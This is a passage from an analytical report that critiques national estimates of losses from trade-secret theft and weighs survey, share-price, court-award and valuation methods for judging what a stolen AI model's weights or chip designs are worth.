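| Fraud by employees and managers | $3.5 trillion | 5% | World | No |
| Illicit financial flows | $947 billion | 3.7% | 55 developing countries | No |
| Tax evasion | $450 billion | 3.25% | United States | No |
| Software piracy | $64.3 billion | 0.1% | World | No |

Only four of the eight activities fall in the range, which is half rather than most. One of the four is R&D, which is not a crime, so only three of the seven illicit activities are in the range, and corruption only just is. Passman's report gives no reason for leaving out the other four illicit activities. Including all seven would have given a range of 0.1% to 5%, or $18 billion to $900 billion in the Commission's $18 trillion economy. Software piracy, the only one of the seven that consists purely of taking intellectual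 property, has by far the smallest share.

The seven amounts also measure different things. The tax-evasion figure is money that taxpayers owe the government but keep. The narcotics figure is a cost to society, including medical treatment and lost work. The black-market figure, from a crowd-sourced database called Havocscope, adds up the value of trades as different as illegal gambling and art theft. Even if each amount were exact, it would be unclear what they have in common that should also be true of trade-secret theft.

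The worst problem is that the calculation uses no data on trade-secret theft. If theft doubled next year, or stopped, the percentages for corruption and narcotics would not change and neither would the estimate, so it cannot be used to tell whether a control has worked.

Dan Ciuriak and Maria Ptashkina make several of these criticisms in their 2021 paper, *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*. They argue that the chosen activities resemble trade-secret theft only in being illegal. That is slightly unfair, since Passman's report points out that corrupt insiders commit both fraud and trade-secret theft, but sharing a type of offender is no reason to expect the two crimes to cost the same.

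They also object to the use of R&D. If R&D spending shows what new trade secrets are worth, a loss of up to 3% of GDP would mean that companies lose more secrets each year than they create. Sumner compares this to claiming that shoplifting exceeds the total revenue of shops. The objection isn't quite decisive, because a thief can take secrets that a company built up over decades, and a successful secret may be worth many times what it cost. But it does show that R&D doesn't belong on the chart, since research spending gives some indication of how much there is to steal, while the other seven amounts are meant to indicate how much thieves take.

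Their third argument is that American courts award only about $100 million a year in trade-secret cases, less than 0.06% of $180 billion, and that profit-seeking companies would hardly give up the rest without suing. The low awards make very large losses less likely but don't rule them out, because a company cannot sue over a theft it has not noticed and may have little hope of collecting from a thief abroad.

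Other publications still repeated the range, and it became associated with new authorities. Searle repeated it in research for the British government, correctly labelling it an industry estimate. CyberScoop's *Experts warn Congress of the return of Chinese IP theft* credited the $180 billion to $540 billion to Lloyd's, the British insurer. A reader who saw the numbers under the names of the IP Commission, the British government and Lloyd's could easily think that three organisations had measured the losses separately.

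### A substitute based on shoplifting

Ciuriak and Ptashkina propose a different proxy, retail "shrinkage", the stock that shops lose to shoplifters, dishonest employees and cheating suppliers. They think it resembles trade-secret theft more closely than narcotics or tax evasion do. Shops and trade-secret owners both guard their property in proportion to its value, and employees are among the main culprits in both kinds of theft. Shops also tolerate some theft when preventing it would cost more than it saves.

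American retailers lost 1.62% of their inventory in 2019, by the paper's account. To turn the rate into dollars, Ciuriak and Ptashkina needed a lawful flow from which thieves might take a similar fraction. Since the political dispute was about theft by other countries, they chose what foreigners paid that year to use American intellectual property:

$128.7 billion × 1.62% ≈ $2.1 billion

The $2.1 billion is about 0.01% of GDP and one eighty-sixth of the Commission's low figure for trade secrets. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the $2.1 billion leaves out theft between American companies. By the paper's own reasoning, that omission is large, since most cases involve former employees, who seldom move to another country.

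Ciuriak and Ptashkina reasonably expect cross-border losses to be small generally, because written knowledge alone is seldom enough to make a competitive product. The technology in expired patents is free to everyone, yet most developing countries do not use it to make what rich countries made twenty years ago, because they lack the skilled people and unwritten know-how. This argument applies unusually poorly to model weights, because a thief with suitable chips can run them as they are.

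The estimate deserves the same scrutiny as the one it replaces, because it also assumes that one kind of theft resembles another. The idea that owners keep theft to a tolerable level depends on their being able to detect it. Shops can measure shrinkage by counting stock, and a manager who sees losses rise buys more cameras. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may underspend on security for years without finding out.

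The choice of base matters even more than the rate. The USITC roundtable summary cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that American companies' trade secrets are worth $5 trillion, but warns that such values are very hard to establish. Applying the same 1.62% to that total gives $81 billion a year, 39 times as much. This base is arguably closer to the retail model, since inventory is the stock a shop owns and not its income from customers abroad. But companies don't keep their secrets on open shelves, so the analogy can't settle which base is right.

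Foreign receipts are also a flawed base because they shrink when theft replaces licensing. Cohen notes that China's share of the world's information-technology exports rose from 2% in 1996 to 33% in 2015, although China bought very little technology directly from the United States. He infers that its manufacturers probably owe a great deal in unpaid royalties. If so, the formula gives a lower estimate of theft for a country that takes more without paying. The base also excludes secrets that their owners will not license to anyone, which for an AI company may include the weights of its best model.

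The $2.1 billion figure is therefore useful mainly for showing that switching to an analogy at least as reasonable as the first can change the estimate by a factor of 86. It is not a better measurement than the $180 billion.

### The claim that the true loss is $5 trillion

Other critics think the Commission's range is far too low. *The U.S. Needs a More Accurate Estimate of China’s Commercial Espionage*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, puts China's annual theft from the United States at $5 trillion or more. It starts from the reasonable point that spies try to avoid discovery, so the losses companies detect and report must be a fraction of the total.

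To estimate that fraction, the article uses Soviet espionage, for which historians have records from the spies' side, such as the Mitrokhin Archive. A "cursory count" of cases gives about 25 undetected operations for every one that the victim knew about. The article assumes that this ratio holds for Chinese theft, and for dollars as well as operations. It multiplies $225 billion by 25 to get $5.6 trillion.

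Multiplying the $225 billion by 25 is a mistake because most of that figure already includes undetected theft. The IP Commission's own account shows that $180 billion of it is 1% of GDP, a percentage that CREATe.org and PwC meant to cover all trade-secret theft, discovered or not. The rest is mostly counterfeit goods and pirated software, and a ratio for secret intelligence operations does not apply to those. None of the $225 billion is specific to China.

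Court awards cover only a small part of the losses that companies know about, but they do come from detected cases. Courts award about $100 million a year, and multiplying that by 25 gives $2.5 billion. This is no more trustworthy than the trillions as an estimate of the total, but it shows that the trillions come from the base figure and not from the multiplier drawn from the Soviet archives.

The ratio is also doubtful. A government can keep its theft of diplomatic cables secret for decades, but a company that steals a design usually has to sell something based on it, and the owner may recognise the product. Large commercial thefts might therefore be discovered more often than small ones, so the undetected thefts would be numerous but cause smaller losses on average. State espionage may be a closer comparison for AI, because an intelligence agency could run a stolen model privately and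 never sell anything.

The article acknowledges that $5.6 trillion is 20% of America's 2023 GDP, and suggests comparing it instead with the value of American businesses, which it puts at $110 trillion. Half of that figure is an assumption about private companies. On this basis, China would be taking about 5% a year. But most of that value lies in factories, brands, customers and other things that nobody can copy from a server. A closer comparison is the Chamber of Commerce's figure of $5 trillion for all the trade secrets that American companies own, and China would have to take more than that entire amount every year.

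### What the critics still accept

Cohen thinks the national totals are weak but useful as a sign of a real and lasting harm that nobody has found a good way to measure. He says most totals omit real costs, such as unpaid royalties, legal fees and technology that companies are pressured to hand over in joint ventures. He also says the totals may be too high, partly because people tend to treat the United States as the overwhelming victim when much of the copied property belongs to Europeans and others. As a better-researched figure, he cites the US International Trade Commission's estimate of about $48 billion, which it reached by asking companies about their losses to Chinese infringement.

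Cohen finds it remarkable that the totals have stayed so similar for two decades while methods and definitions changed. In the 2000s "IP theft" meant mostly fake goods and pirated films, and by 2017 it meant mostly trade secrets. The similarity should probably worry an analyst, because two independent measurements of such different things would be unlikely to produce such similar totals. People may be more willing to accept a new estimate that is near the old one.

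Even Sumner, who calls the studies nearly worthless, expects losses in the billions or tens of billions of dollars, because information is easy to copy and makes up a growing part of the economy. He acknowledges that this is intuition. The critics therefore accept that theft does harm, but an analyst still has no reliable amount to compare with the cost of a control. The totals also don't separate theft by insiders from theft by intruders, or losses at AI companies from losses at paint and seed companies.

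The table sets the estimates side by side. Each share is of American GDP in or near the year that the estimate describes.

| Estimate | Dollars a year | Share of GDP | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI press release of 2002, cited by GAO | $200–250 billion | About 2% | American companies' losses to counterfeiting; the number probably began as world sales of fakes |
| Academic studies, cited by the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive | $2–400 billion or more | 0.01–2.8% | Losses from economic espionage, by differing methods |
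| Intelligence officials, cited by ABC News | About $50 billion | 0.3% | Research and development lost to hacking, piracy and insiders in 2009 |
| IP Commission, total | $225–600 billion | 1.25–3.3% | Counterfeit goods, pirated software and trade-secret theft |
| IP Commission, trade secrets only, using the percentages in Passman | $180–540 billion | 1–3% | All trade-secret theft, by analogy with other illicit activities |
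| Ciuriak and Ptashkina | $2.1 billion | 0.01% | Trade-secret theft across borders, by analogy with shop theft |
| The same 1.62% rate applied to the $5 trillion cited by USITC | $81 billion | 0.4% | All trade-secret theft, by the same analogy on a different base |
| The Cipher Brief | $5.6 trillion | 20% | Theft by China, from the Commission's low total multiplied by 25 |

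## Measure losses at the firms that were robbed

The national totals rest mostly on analogies, so an analyst may do better to start from companies that lost something. Researchers have asked companies about their losses, tracked sales after recorded breaches, measured how share prices moved when a theft became public, and added up court awards. All four methods are meant to measure the owner's loss, so even a perfect result would leave out the thief's gain and any harm to security.

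### Asking companies what they lost

The $48 billion estimate that Cohen prefers to the larger totals comes from the U.S. International Trade Commission's *China* (2011). The commission mailed a questionnaire to 5,670 companies in October 2010. It chose companies in 24 industries that rely on intellectual property, such as software, drugs and machinery, and added owners of leading trademarks and companies with investments in China. About 45% of the companies that received the questionnaire answered it. From the answers, staff estimated that infringement in China cost companies that rely on intellectual property $48.2 billion in 2009, with a range of $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion.

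Of the $48.2 billion, the estimate attributes $23.7 billion to copyright infringement and only $1.1 billion to misappropriated trade secrets. Companies could not assign another $16 billion to any type, so the trade-secret figure may be too low. Still, someone who cites $48.2 billion in support of a rule on model weights is citing mostly copyright piracy and unclassified losses. Respondents also named stolen trade secrets among their main worries about China, which fits poorly with such a small amount. They may fear theft more than they suffer from it, or they may find losses from a stolen process harder to estimate than losses from a pirated film.

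Almost half the companies took their estimates of lost American sales from third parties such as industry associations, and more than 90% did so for lost royalties. The survey is therefore only partly an independent check on industry figures. Lost sales make up $36.6 billion, most of the total, so lost profit must be smaller than the total.

Much of the estimate is extrapolated. Staff weighted each answer by the number of companies in the industry divided by the number that responded, so if 100 companies out of 5,000 replied, each reply counted 50 times. Where the unweighted answers added up to more than the statistical lower limit, staff reported that sum as the lower limit. The lopsided range suggests that they did this for the total. If so, respondents reported $14.2 billion in losses, and the other $34 billion is extrapolated to companies that the agency never heard from.

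The U.S. International Trade Commission also reports this range with only 80% confidence, rather than the more usual 95%. That confidence level accounts for chance variation in which companies answered, but not for wrong answers.

### How one answer can add billions

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why a single wrong answer can outweigh all the correct ones in a survey of losses. Most people or companies lose nothing to a given crime, and a few lose a great deal. Even a representative sample may therefore include only one or two of the companies that bear most of the losses. Errors also don't cancel out, because a reported loss can be far too high but can't be below zero.

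Suppose 1,000 companies answer a survey and each stands for 100 companies in the economy. Twenty of them lost $1 million each to theft, and the rest lost nothing. The correct estimate is:

20 × $1 million × 100 = $2 billion

Now one of the unaffected companies enters $50 million by mistake, perhaps because it gives the value of a project instead of a loss. That answer alone adds:

$50 million × 100 = $5 billion

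The estimate rises to $7 billion. Understated losses could not offset this increase, because the total would fall by only $2 billion even if all twenty victims reported zero losses.

Errors of this size have occurred in careful government surveys. In 1983, one wrongly recorded answer in a Federal Reserve survey raised the estimate of American household wealth by $1 trillion, or 10%. In the Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft, staff discarded two answers out of almost 5,000. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, tripling it. One respondent tried to report a $999,999 "theft of intellectual property" as identity theft.

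Florêncio and Herley advise readers to ignore any loss survey that does not publish a median or some other measure of concentration. A mean far above the median is a sign that a few large answers dominate. In the invented survey, the median loss among the 21 companies that report one is $1 million, but the mean is $3.3 million.

The trade survey has some protection against this problem. Its designers tried to reach every owner of a leading trademark and every investor in China on their lists, so those companies' answers had weights only slightly above one. An error in one of those answers would add little more than its own amount to the total. But the U.S. International Trade Commission warns that an unusual company with a high weight could still distort the results. When staff added up the weighted sales figures, the total was far higher than the Census Bureau's, so they scaled the survey's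 dollar values down to match. They could not check the losses the same way because there is no census of thefts.

Florêncio and Herley think such errors nearly always push estimates upward, but this is less certain for trade secrets. A company that lost $50 million and answers zero removes $5 billion from the same total, and victims of trade-secret theft have reasons to answer zero. Searle notes that companies hesitate to reveal even that they have trade secrets, and that admitting a theft can damage their reputation. Other victims do not know about the theft. A survey's estimate of trade-secret losses could therefore be far too high or far too low, and readers could not tell which from the published total alone.

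### Following sales after a breach

Losses can also be estimated from company accounts, without relying on the victim's own guess. Alma Economics' *Economic Impact of Intellectual Property and Knowledge Assets Theft from Cyber Attacks* (2025), a consultancy's study for the British government, combined a list of publicly known cyber incidents from the data company Zywave with the accounts of British companies in Moody's FAME database. Matching names and postcodes produced a sample of 3,570 companies with complete accounts for 2014 to 2023. Of these, 78 had suffered a total of 95 incidents.

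The researchers then ran a regression that compared a company's sales growth in the year of an incident with its growth in other years, after allowing for conditions that affect every company. Suppose a company's sales usually grow by 5%, and a bad year for the economy lowers every company's growth by one percentage point. The company's predicted growth for that year is 4%. If it suffers a breach that year and grows by only 2%, the researchers would attribute the two-point shortfall to the breach.

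Across all companies, an incident was associated with about 2% lower sales growth that year. This result was not statistically significant. If incidents had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 60% of the time. Alma Economics keeps the 2% as its best available estimate because the sample was small and earlier research also suggests a small effect. That is a defensible working assumption, but the data give almost no reason to prefer 2% to zero.

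For small and medium-sized companies, with annual sales below £44 million, growth was 16% lower, a gap so large that chance would produce it less than 1% of the time. But this much stronger result comes from only 18 incidents, so a few companies that had a bad year for other reasons could have changed it considerably.

Alma Economics also concludes that companies tend to recover within a year. Small companies' growth in the following year was higher than usual by 14% in one version of the model and 7% in another, but both increases could be due to chance. Without a rebound, sales would resume their normal growth from a level 16% lower. The study's own examples suggest that this often happens, because sales frequently rose again after an attack but typically did not return to their earlier level.

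More basically, the thieves may not have taken intellectual property at all. Zywave's records do not identify such thefts, so the researchers used every incident in the category "Data – Malicious Breach", which includes thefts of personal information and cases in which data were only at risk. Two of the small companies that Alma Economics describes were in recreation and in accommodation and food, where intruders are more likely to find customers' details than valuable designs. The 16% may largely reflect the cost of losing customers' data.

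The choice of companies also affects the result. Each company had to have accounts for ten consecutive years and still be active, which excludes any company that a theft drove out of business and every company founded after 2014.

### From £1 billion to £8.5 billion

To turn these percentages into a national total, Alma Economics had to estimate how many companies suffer such thefts. In a 2024 government survey, half of British businesses reported a cyber attack or breach in the previous year, and 13% of those reported a harmful outcome. The researchers took one in 13 of the harmful outcomes, or 7.7%, to involve stolen intellectual property:

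50% × 13% × 7.7% ≈ 0.5% of companies

They multiplied this share by the estimated falls in sales and by private-sector output, which gave a loss of about £1 billion in 2024, or 0.04% of GDP.

That calculation assumes that all the incidents in Zywave's records were successful thefts. If the records mix successful and failed attempts, the 16% is an average over both, and it should apply to every company that suffered either. For this case the researchers dropped the 13%:

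50% × 7.7% ≈ 3.8% of companies

The total rises to £8.5 billion, or 0.30% of GDP, when the incidents and the falls in sales stay the same and only the assumption about what the records contain changes.

The higher total is hard to believe. Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages, was the most common attack in the government survey, and most attacks did no harm. A company that deletes a phishing email is very unlikely to lose 16% of its growth, and few such emails end up in a database of publicly known incidents. Alma Economics also thinks the true total is closer to £1 billion.

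More than 80% of even the lower total comes from small companies, so most of this national estimate depends on those 18 incidents. The calculation also treats a company's lost sales as lost national output, although the customers may have gone to another British supplier.

### Reading the loss from share prices

An event study uses share prices to estimate how much investors think a piece of news has cost a company. Researchers first work out how the share usually moves with the market. Suppose it moves 1.2% for every 1% the market moves. If the market falls 1% on the day news of a theft breaks, they expect the share to fall 1.2%. If the share falls 3% instead, the extra 1.8 percentage points are the "abnormal return". For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $180 million. Researchers usually add up several days of abnormal returns, because news can leak early and investors may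 take time to react.

*Surprisingly Small* (Searle and Vivian, 2021) applied this method to American criminal cases. Searle and Vivian searched the records of all 94 federal district courts for trade-secret prosecutions between 1996 and 2020 and found 214 cases, which yielded 103 events with a publicly traded victim. Over the eleven trading days around the first public news, the victims' shares fell an average of roughly 0.1% more than expected, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Carr and Gorman (2001) had found a fall of 0.89% on the day of the news, but their study covered only 11 cases.

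Some groups of victims did worse than the average:

| Victims | Events | Abnormal return over eleven trading days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 103 | −0.05% to −0.15% |
| At least one defendant was a company | 7 | −6.3% to −7.2% |
| Secret worth about $12 million or more | 28 | −2.4% |
| Thief came from outside the company | 22 | −2.3% |
| Research spending at least 10% of sales | 37 | −1.2% to −1.6% |

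The result for corporate defendants held up best under different statistical tests, but it comes from only seven events. It makes sense, because a rival company can use a stolen secret at once, whereas an employee who takes one still has to find a buyer. The results for outsiders and for research-heavy companies passed some tests and narrowly failed others. Searle and Vivian compared 15 characteristics of thefts and victims, so one or two would probably have looked significant at the 10% level by chance.

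The average close to zero does not show that the thefts were harmless, because the victims included companies as large as General Electric and DuPont. The typical secret was worth $2.7 million, by the geometric mean of the values that prosecutors, defendants and courts put on it. For a company worth $50 billion, losing that amount would be a loss of about 0.005% of its value, too small to distinguish from the ordinary daily movements of its share price. Even a $100 million loss would be only 0.2% of its value.

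Investors often hear about a theft only when prosecutors bring charges, and an arrest is partly good news because it may stop the thief from using the secret. Searle and Vivian suggest that investors may also regard theft as a routine cost of business, already reflected in the share price. If they are right, the method measures only the part of the loss that investors did not expect.

A large fall in a share price can be misleading too. AMSC, an American company that made wind-turbine technology, lost more than $1 billion in market value after its Chinese customer Sinovel stole that technology in 2011. But Sinovel had also failed to pay for more than $800 million of goods and services it had agreed to buy. The theft may have allowed Sinovel to do without AMSC, in which case the lost business is part of the cost of the theft. Nobody can tell from the share price how much of the fall would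 have happened if Sinovel had broken the contract but stolen nothing.

### Adding up what courts award

In 2018 an American court convicted Sinovel and imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in compensation, according to Alma Economics. The compensation is less than 6% of the market value that AMSC lost, so an estimate of the loss based on AMSC's share price is about 17 times as large as one based on the compensation.

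Ciuriak and Ptashkina report American awards of $100 million a year in all trade-secret cases, which would come to roughly $3 billion over three decades. This figure is useful because an opponent had the chance to dispute each claim before a judge or jury accepted it. But it is not a strict minimum for owners' losses, because a court may base an award on what the thief gained.

A few cases dominate the totals in court records, as they do in surveys. Searle and Vivian found valuations of the stolen secrets for 87 of their events, ranging from $7,500 to $3.16 billion, with an average of about $95 million. The valuations total about $8.3 billion, and the largest accounts for 38% of that. Without it, the average would be about $59 million. An analyst who multiplied the average by a guess at the number of thefts would therefore be relying heavily on one disputed valuation.

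The larger gap is the victims who never go to court. A company that knows about the theft and could collect damages may still not sue, because it fears offending a government whose market it needs or exposing more of the secret in court. In the survey by the U.S. International Trade Commission, only 0.6% of the companies that reported material losses from trade-secret theft in China had brought a case there. Some may have sued elsewhere, but an estimate based on Chinese court records would have missed nearly all of these companies.

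Small companies may not survive long enough to sue. Alma Economics describes a British manufacturer whose technology a large American firm copied in the late 2000s. The manufacturer dismissed most of its workforce while it pursued the case in American courts. It eventually won an eight-figure sum, without which it would probably have closed. A similar company that could not afford the lawyers would have lost just as much, but a tally of court awards would miss its loss.

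Trends in litigation are also a poor guide to trends in theft. Searle cites 14% annual growth in American trade-secret litigation between 2001 and 2012, enough to quadruple the number of cases. Thefts may have increased, but owners may also have become more willing to sue.

### What these methods would miss at an AI developer

An event study can't measure the loss when someone copies the weights of a private AI company's best model, because the company has no daily share price. Investors value the company when they buy new shares, but months may pass between sales, and a new model or a change in the market could move the valuation far more than the theft. If the company has a listed parent worth $2 trillion, a $1 billion loss is 0.05% of the parent's value, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in its share price.

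Fast growth also hides losses in the accounts. Say the developer's revenue would have risen from $1 billion to $3 billion, but competition from a stolen copy holds it to $2.8 billion. The theft has cost $200 million in sales, but the accounts show revenue almost tripling. To find the loss, an analyst would need to forecast revenue without the theft to within about 7%, and few people can forecast a young company that accurately. The model that Alma Economics used relies on a company's growth in other years, which works for a manufacturer with a steady record but poorly for a developer that doubles one year and quadruples the next.

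A company that does not know about a theft will truthfully answer "none" in a survey. It will not sue, and the theft will not appear in a list of public incidents. Statistical adjustments help little. Weighting uses the answers of similar companies to make up for those that did not return a questionnaire, so it cannot account for a type of theft that no respondent noticed.

The methods are most likely to work when a commercial rival steals the weights and sells a service based on them. The owner might recognise patterns typical of its model in the rival's answers, identify customers it lost, and sue the rival. If an intelligence agency steals the weights and sells nothing, all four methods would put the loss at zero.

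## Put a value on the weights, checkpoint or dataset

Company records often won't show what a theft cost an AI developer, but an analyst can instead estimate what the stolen asset was worth. Because the owner still has its copy, this value is usually a ceiling on the owner's loss rather than a measure of it. The value also helps show how much a thief might have saved.

### Cost, price and income

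Accountants have three standard ways to value an intangible asset. The cost method uses what the owner spent on it, or what an equivalent would cost to produce today. The market method uses the price of something similar. The income method adds up the extra profit the owner expects from the asset, and discounts later years because money received sooner can earn interest. Reid, Searle and Vishnubhakat, in *What's It Worth to Keep a Secret?*, sort valuations of stolen trade secrets into the same three groups and think the income models have the strongest theoretical basis.

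Suppose a model's weights bring in $400 million of extra profit in their first year and $100 million in their second, after which better models have replaced them. At a discount rate of 10%, they are worth:

$400 million / 1.1 + $100 million / 1.1² ≈ $446 million

A common shortcut divides one year's profit by the interest rate. Here it gives $4 billion, nine times as much, because it treats the first year's profit as if it would continue forever. That makes it badly wrong for a model that will be out of date in two years, though it might work for a soft-drink recipe.

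A theft would rarely wipe out all of this income. If competition from a stolen copy cut profits to $300 million in the first year and $50 million in the second, the owner would lose $100 million and then $50 million. Those losses are worth about $132 million today, less than a third of the $446 million the weights are worth in this example.

There is also an indirect method, which infers a secret's value from what its owner spends on guarding it. Reid and colleagues set out a model by David Friedman, William Landes and Richard Posner in which a company minimises this sum:

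(p + q − pq) × L + x + y

L is the value of the secret. The chance of theft is p, which falls as the company spends more on preventing theft (x). The chance of losing the secret through accident or reverse engineering is q, which falls with a separate budget (y). A company that has chosen x well will stop where one more dollar of spending reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar, so that:

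L = 1 / [(1 − q) × the fall in p from one more dollar]

If the last $1 million of security spending lowers the yearly chance of theft by 0.1 percentage points, and q is 10%, the company is acting as though the secret were worth about $1.1 billion. The accuracy of this figure depends on how well the company understands its own risk, so low spending may reflect ignorance of the danger more than a secret of low value.

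### What a court can award

American civil law provides three kinds of damages for the theft of a trade secret. Actual loss is what the theft cost the owner, such as lost profit. Unjust enrichment is what the thief gained. A reasonable royalty is what the thief would have paid for a licence. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that 47 states had adopted when Reid and colleagues wrote, lets an owner recover its actual loss plus any unjust enrichment not already counted in that loss. A court may impose a royalty instead. The federal statute on civil claims has the same structure.

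Say a rival uses stolen weights to earn $50 million in profit, and $30 million of that comes from customers who would otherwise have stayed with the owner, at the same profit margin. The owner can claim $30 million for its lost profit and the remaining $20 million as the rival's enrichment. Claiming both $30 million and $50 million would count the profit from those customers twice.

An award of $50 million therefore combines $30 million of owner's loss with $20 million of taker's gain, and the two amounts matter to different controls. An analyst needs this breakdown before using an award from a court record. Royalties are also hard to estimate for a leading model's weights, because the owner might have refused to license them to a competitor at any price. The court would then have to imagine a bargain that the two sides would never have struck.

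### "Loss" in criminal sentencing

Criminal courts define loss differently. The federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer prison terms for thefts with larger losses. They use the greater of the loss the victim suffered and the loss the defendant intended, which is the financial harm the defendant purposely tried to inflict.

The gap between this and an economist's valuation can be very large. *United States of America v. Yu Xue*, a federal appeals court decision, concerned a GlaxoSmithKline scientist who had sent about 200 company documents, some containing trade secrets, to a Chinese start-up she had helped found. Both sides accepted that GlaxoSmithKline's actual loss was zero. The government's economist put the intended loss above $1 billion, enough for a recommended sentence of life imprisonment. The trial judge put it at $0 and sentenced Xue to eight months.

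The appeals court upheld that finding. It explained that development cost and market value can help a judge measure an intended loss, but prosecutors must first show that the defendant meant to cause a loss of that size. The start-up had sold nothing based on the documents, and the trial judge was not persuaded that it was developing competing drugs. The government also argued that the theft deprived GlaxoSmithKline of exclusive control of the information, but the court said that losing control is not by itself a financial harm.

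In an earlier case, Yihao Pu copied files of trading algorithms from two high-frequency trading firms, and the trial judge set the loss at what the algorithms had cost to develop. Here too, the appeals court threw out the sentence, because nothing showed that Pu intended a loss equal to that cost.

A judge can use the thief's gain in place of loss "only if there is a loss" that the court cannot reasonably determine, under a provision in force since November 2024 and quoted in *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. If a thief saved $500 million in training costs but the owner lost nothing and the thief intended no loss, the sentencing loss would still be zero. Defendants therefore have good reason to argue for zero. Shan Shi did so after a jury convicted him of conspiring to take secrets about foam for offshore drilling, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United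 States of America v. Shan Shi*.

Positive figures need care too. The sentencing guidelines sort losses into brackets, and the recommended sentence depends only on the bracket, so lawyers have little reason to settle on an exact amount. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of its files before he left for Uber. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he admitted in a plea deal that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million, which was the upper limit of a bracket. That estimate covered only one document, which tracked the project's progress, and prosecutors dropped the other 32 charges as part of the deal. The $1.5 million therefore doesn't measure the value of everything he took.

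The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) describes an update of the loss table's thresholds for inflation, effective November 1, 2026, so plea agreements before and after that date will use different round numbers.

### Values in 95 prosecutions

Reid and colleagues used Justice Department statements, court records and press accounts to collect the values given in 95 federal trade-secret prosecutions of 147 defendants between 1996 and 2008. Most secrets were worth relatively little, typically around $5 million, but the highest valuation was $250 million.

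The values roughly followed a lognormal distribution, with many modest values and a few huge ones, so their logarithms formed a bell curve. Reid and colleagues had expected this. If an asset's value changes each year by a random percentage that doesn't depend on its current size, the changes multiply together over time, and the logarithm of a product of many random factors tends towards a bell curve.

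With a distribution of this shape, the median is a poor guide to the total. For illustration, suppose the median secret is worth $5 million and one in 40 is worth more than $250 million. If the values are exactly lognormal, the average is about $37 million, so multiplying the number of thefts by the median would give only about a seventh of the total.

Reid and colleagues found no notable difference between the estimates from different valuation methods. But they found significant differences between the high and low estimates of secrets' values, and between the values lawyers argued for during prosecution and those judges used at sentencing. They concluded that the government had not made full use of the Economic Espionage Act, the law behind these cases. Judges may instead have been applying the guidelines' narrower idea of loss, as the judge in Xue's case later did.

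These cases probably underrepresent thefts of low-value secrets, because value is among the main things prosecutors consider when they choose a case, and the FBI asks victims for an estimate when they report one. The theory behind the distribution also suits AI poorly, because it assumes that an asset is about as likely to gain value as to lose it, whereas a model's weights lose value almost from the day the company finishes them. The typical value of $5 million comes from older cases, when the stolen secrets were things like chemical formulas and source code, so it is weak evidence about the value of a 2026 model.

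### One theft, several figures

The theft from AMSC, a wind-turbine technology company, shows how widely the figures for a single crime can differ. In a 2015 commentary in Fortune, David Kappos and Pamela Passman described how an AMSC engineer reportedly took code from Wisconsin, decrypted it in Austria and emailed it to China. AMSC discovered the theft by accident when it found its own code at a Sinovel test facility. By the time American prosecutors obtained an indictment, Sinovel had sold turbines containing copies of the software into the United States.

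AMSC's market value fell by more than $1 billion, and Sinovel agreed to pay $57.5 million. The judge who sentenced Sinovel in 2018 found that AMSC's loss exceeded $550 million.

The market value measures what investors thought of AMSC's whole future, including the enormous contract that Sinovel had broken. It also depends on the dates chosen. Kappos and Passman report that the share price fell from $370 to $5, almost 99%, but that was over years in which much else happened to the company. The judge's $550 million was the threshold of the guidelines' highest bracket, so the finding means only that the loss was above that amount, and the judge didn't have to estimate it more exactly. The payment is what AMSC obtained from a Chinese company after seven years, and it is about a tenth of the lowest loss consistent with the court's finding.

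Of the three figures, the court's finding is probably the best measure of the owner's loss, since both sides could contest the evidence. None of the three is a price for the code, because a thief who took the same code but had no turbines to run it on would have caused a small fraction of the damage.

### What Google's stolen files were worth

At the trial of former Google engineer Linwei Ding, the prosecution's evidence about value concerned time more than money. The case centered on 105 documents about how Google designs, builds and connects its AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. A prosecutor told the jury that, according to government experts, the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars to build.

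This argument loosely infers value from development cost. Ten years of work includes chip generations that nobody would want to copy now, and "millions" could mean three million or nine hundred million. A company with the documents would still need engineers who understood them and a factory willing to make the chips.

The income method gives a very different answer. Reuters reported that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. Google kept that edge as long as those companies never saw the files. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) summarises a memorandum in which Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss, citing the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product. They asked for three months of home confinement and no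 restitution. The judge had already called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On September 1, 2026, the judge sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller also reports a $2,500 fine, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a fine of $25,000.

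The restitution order means that the judge did not fully accept the defence's position. But restitution covers the harm that the court attributes to the crime, not the value of the information. The $190,000 is far below any plausible development cost for an AI supercomputer. The prison term doesn't reveal a valuation either, because judges may depart from the recommended range. So the best-known conviction for stealing American AI secrets gives an analyst almost no figures to use in a valuation.

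That did not stop the government from acting. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, MLex reports.

### What it costs to replace a model's weights

Court cases offer no direct precedent for a stolen model, so an analyst has to work out how to apply the valuation methods. The market method is the weakest for weights because companies seldom sell a leading model's weights outright, and the price investors put on an AI company also covers its staff, customers, chips and next model. The market price is clear, however, if anyone can download an equally capable model for free, because a buyer then has little reason to pay for the one being valued.

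The cost method depends heavily on which costs are included. In December 2024 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people still repeated the figure as the cost of the model.

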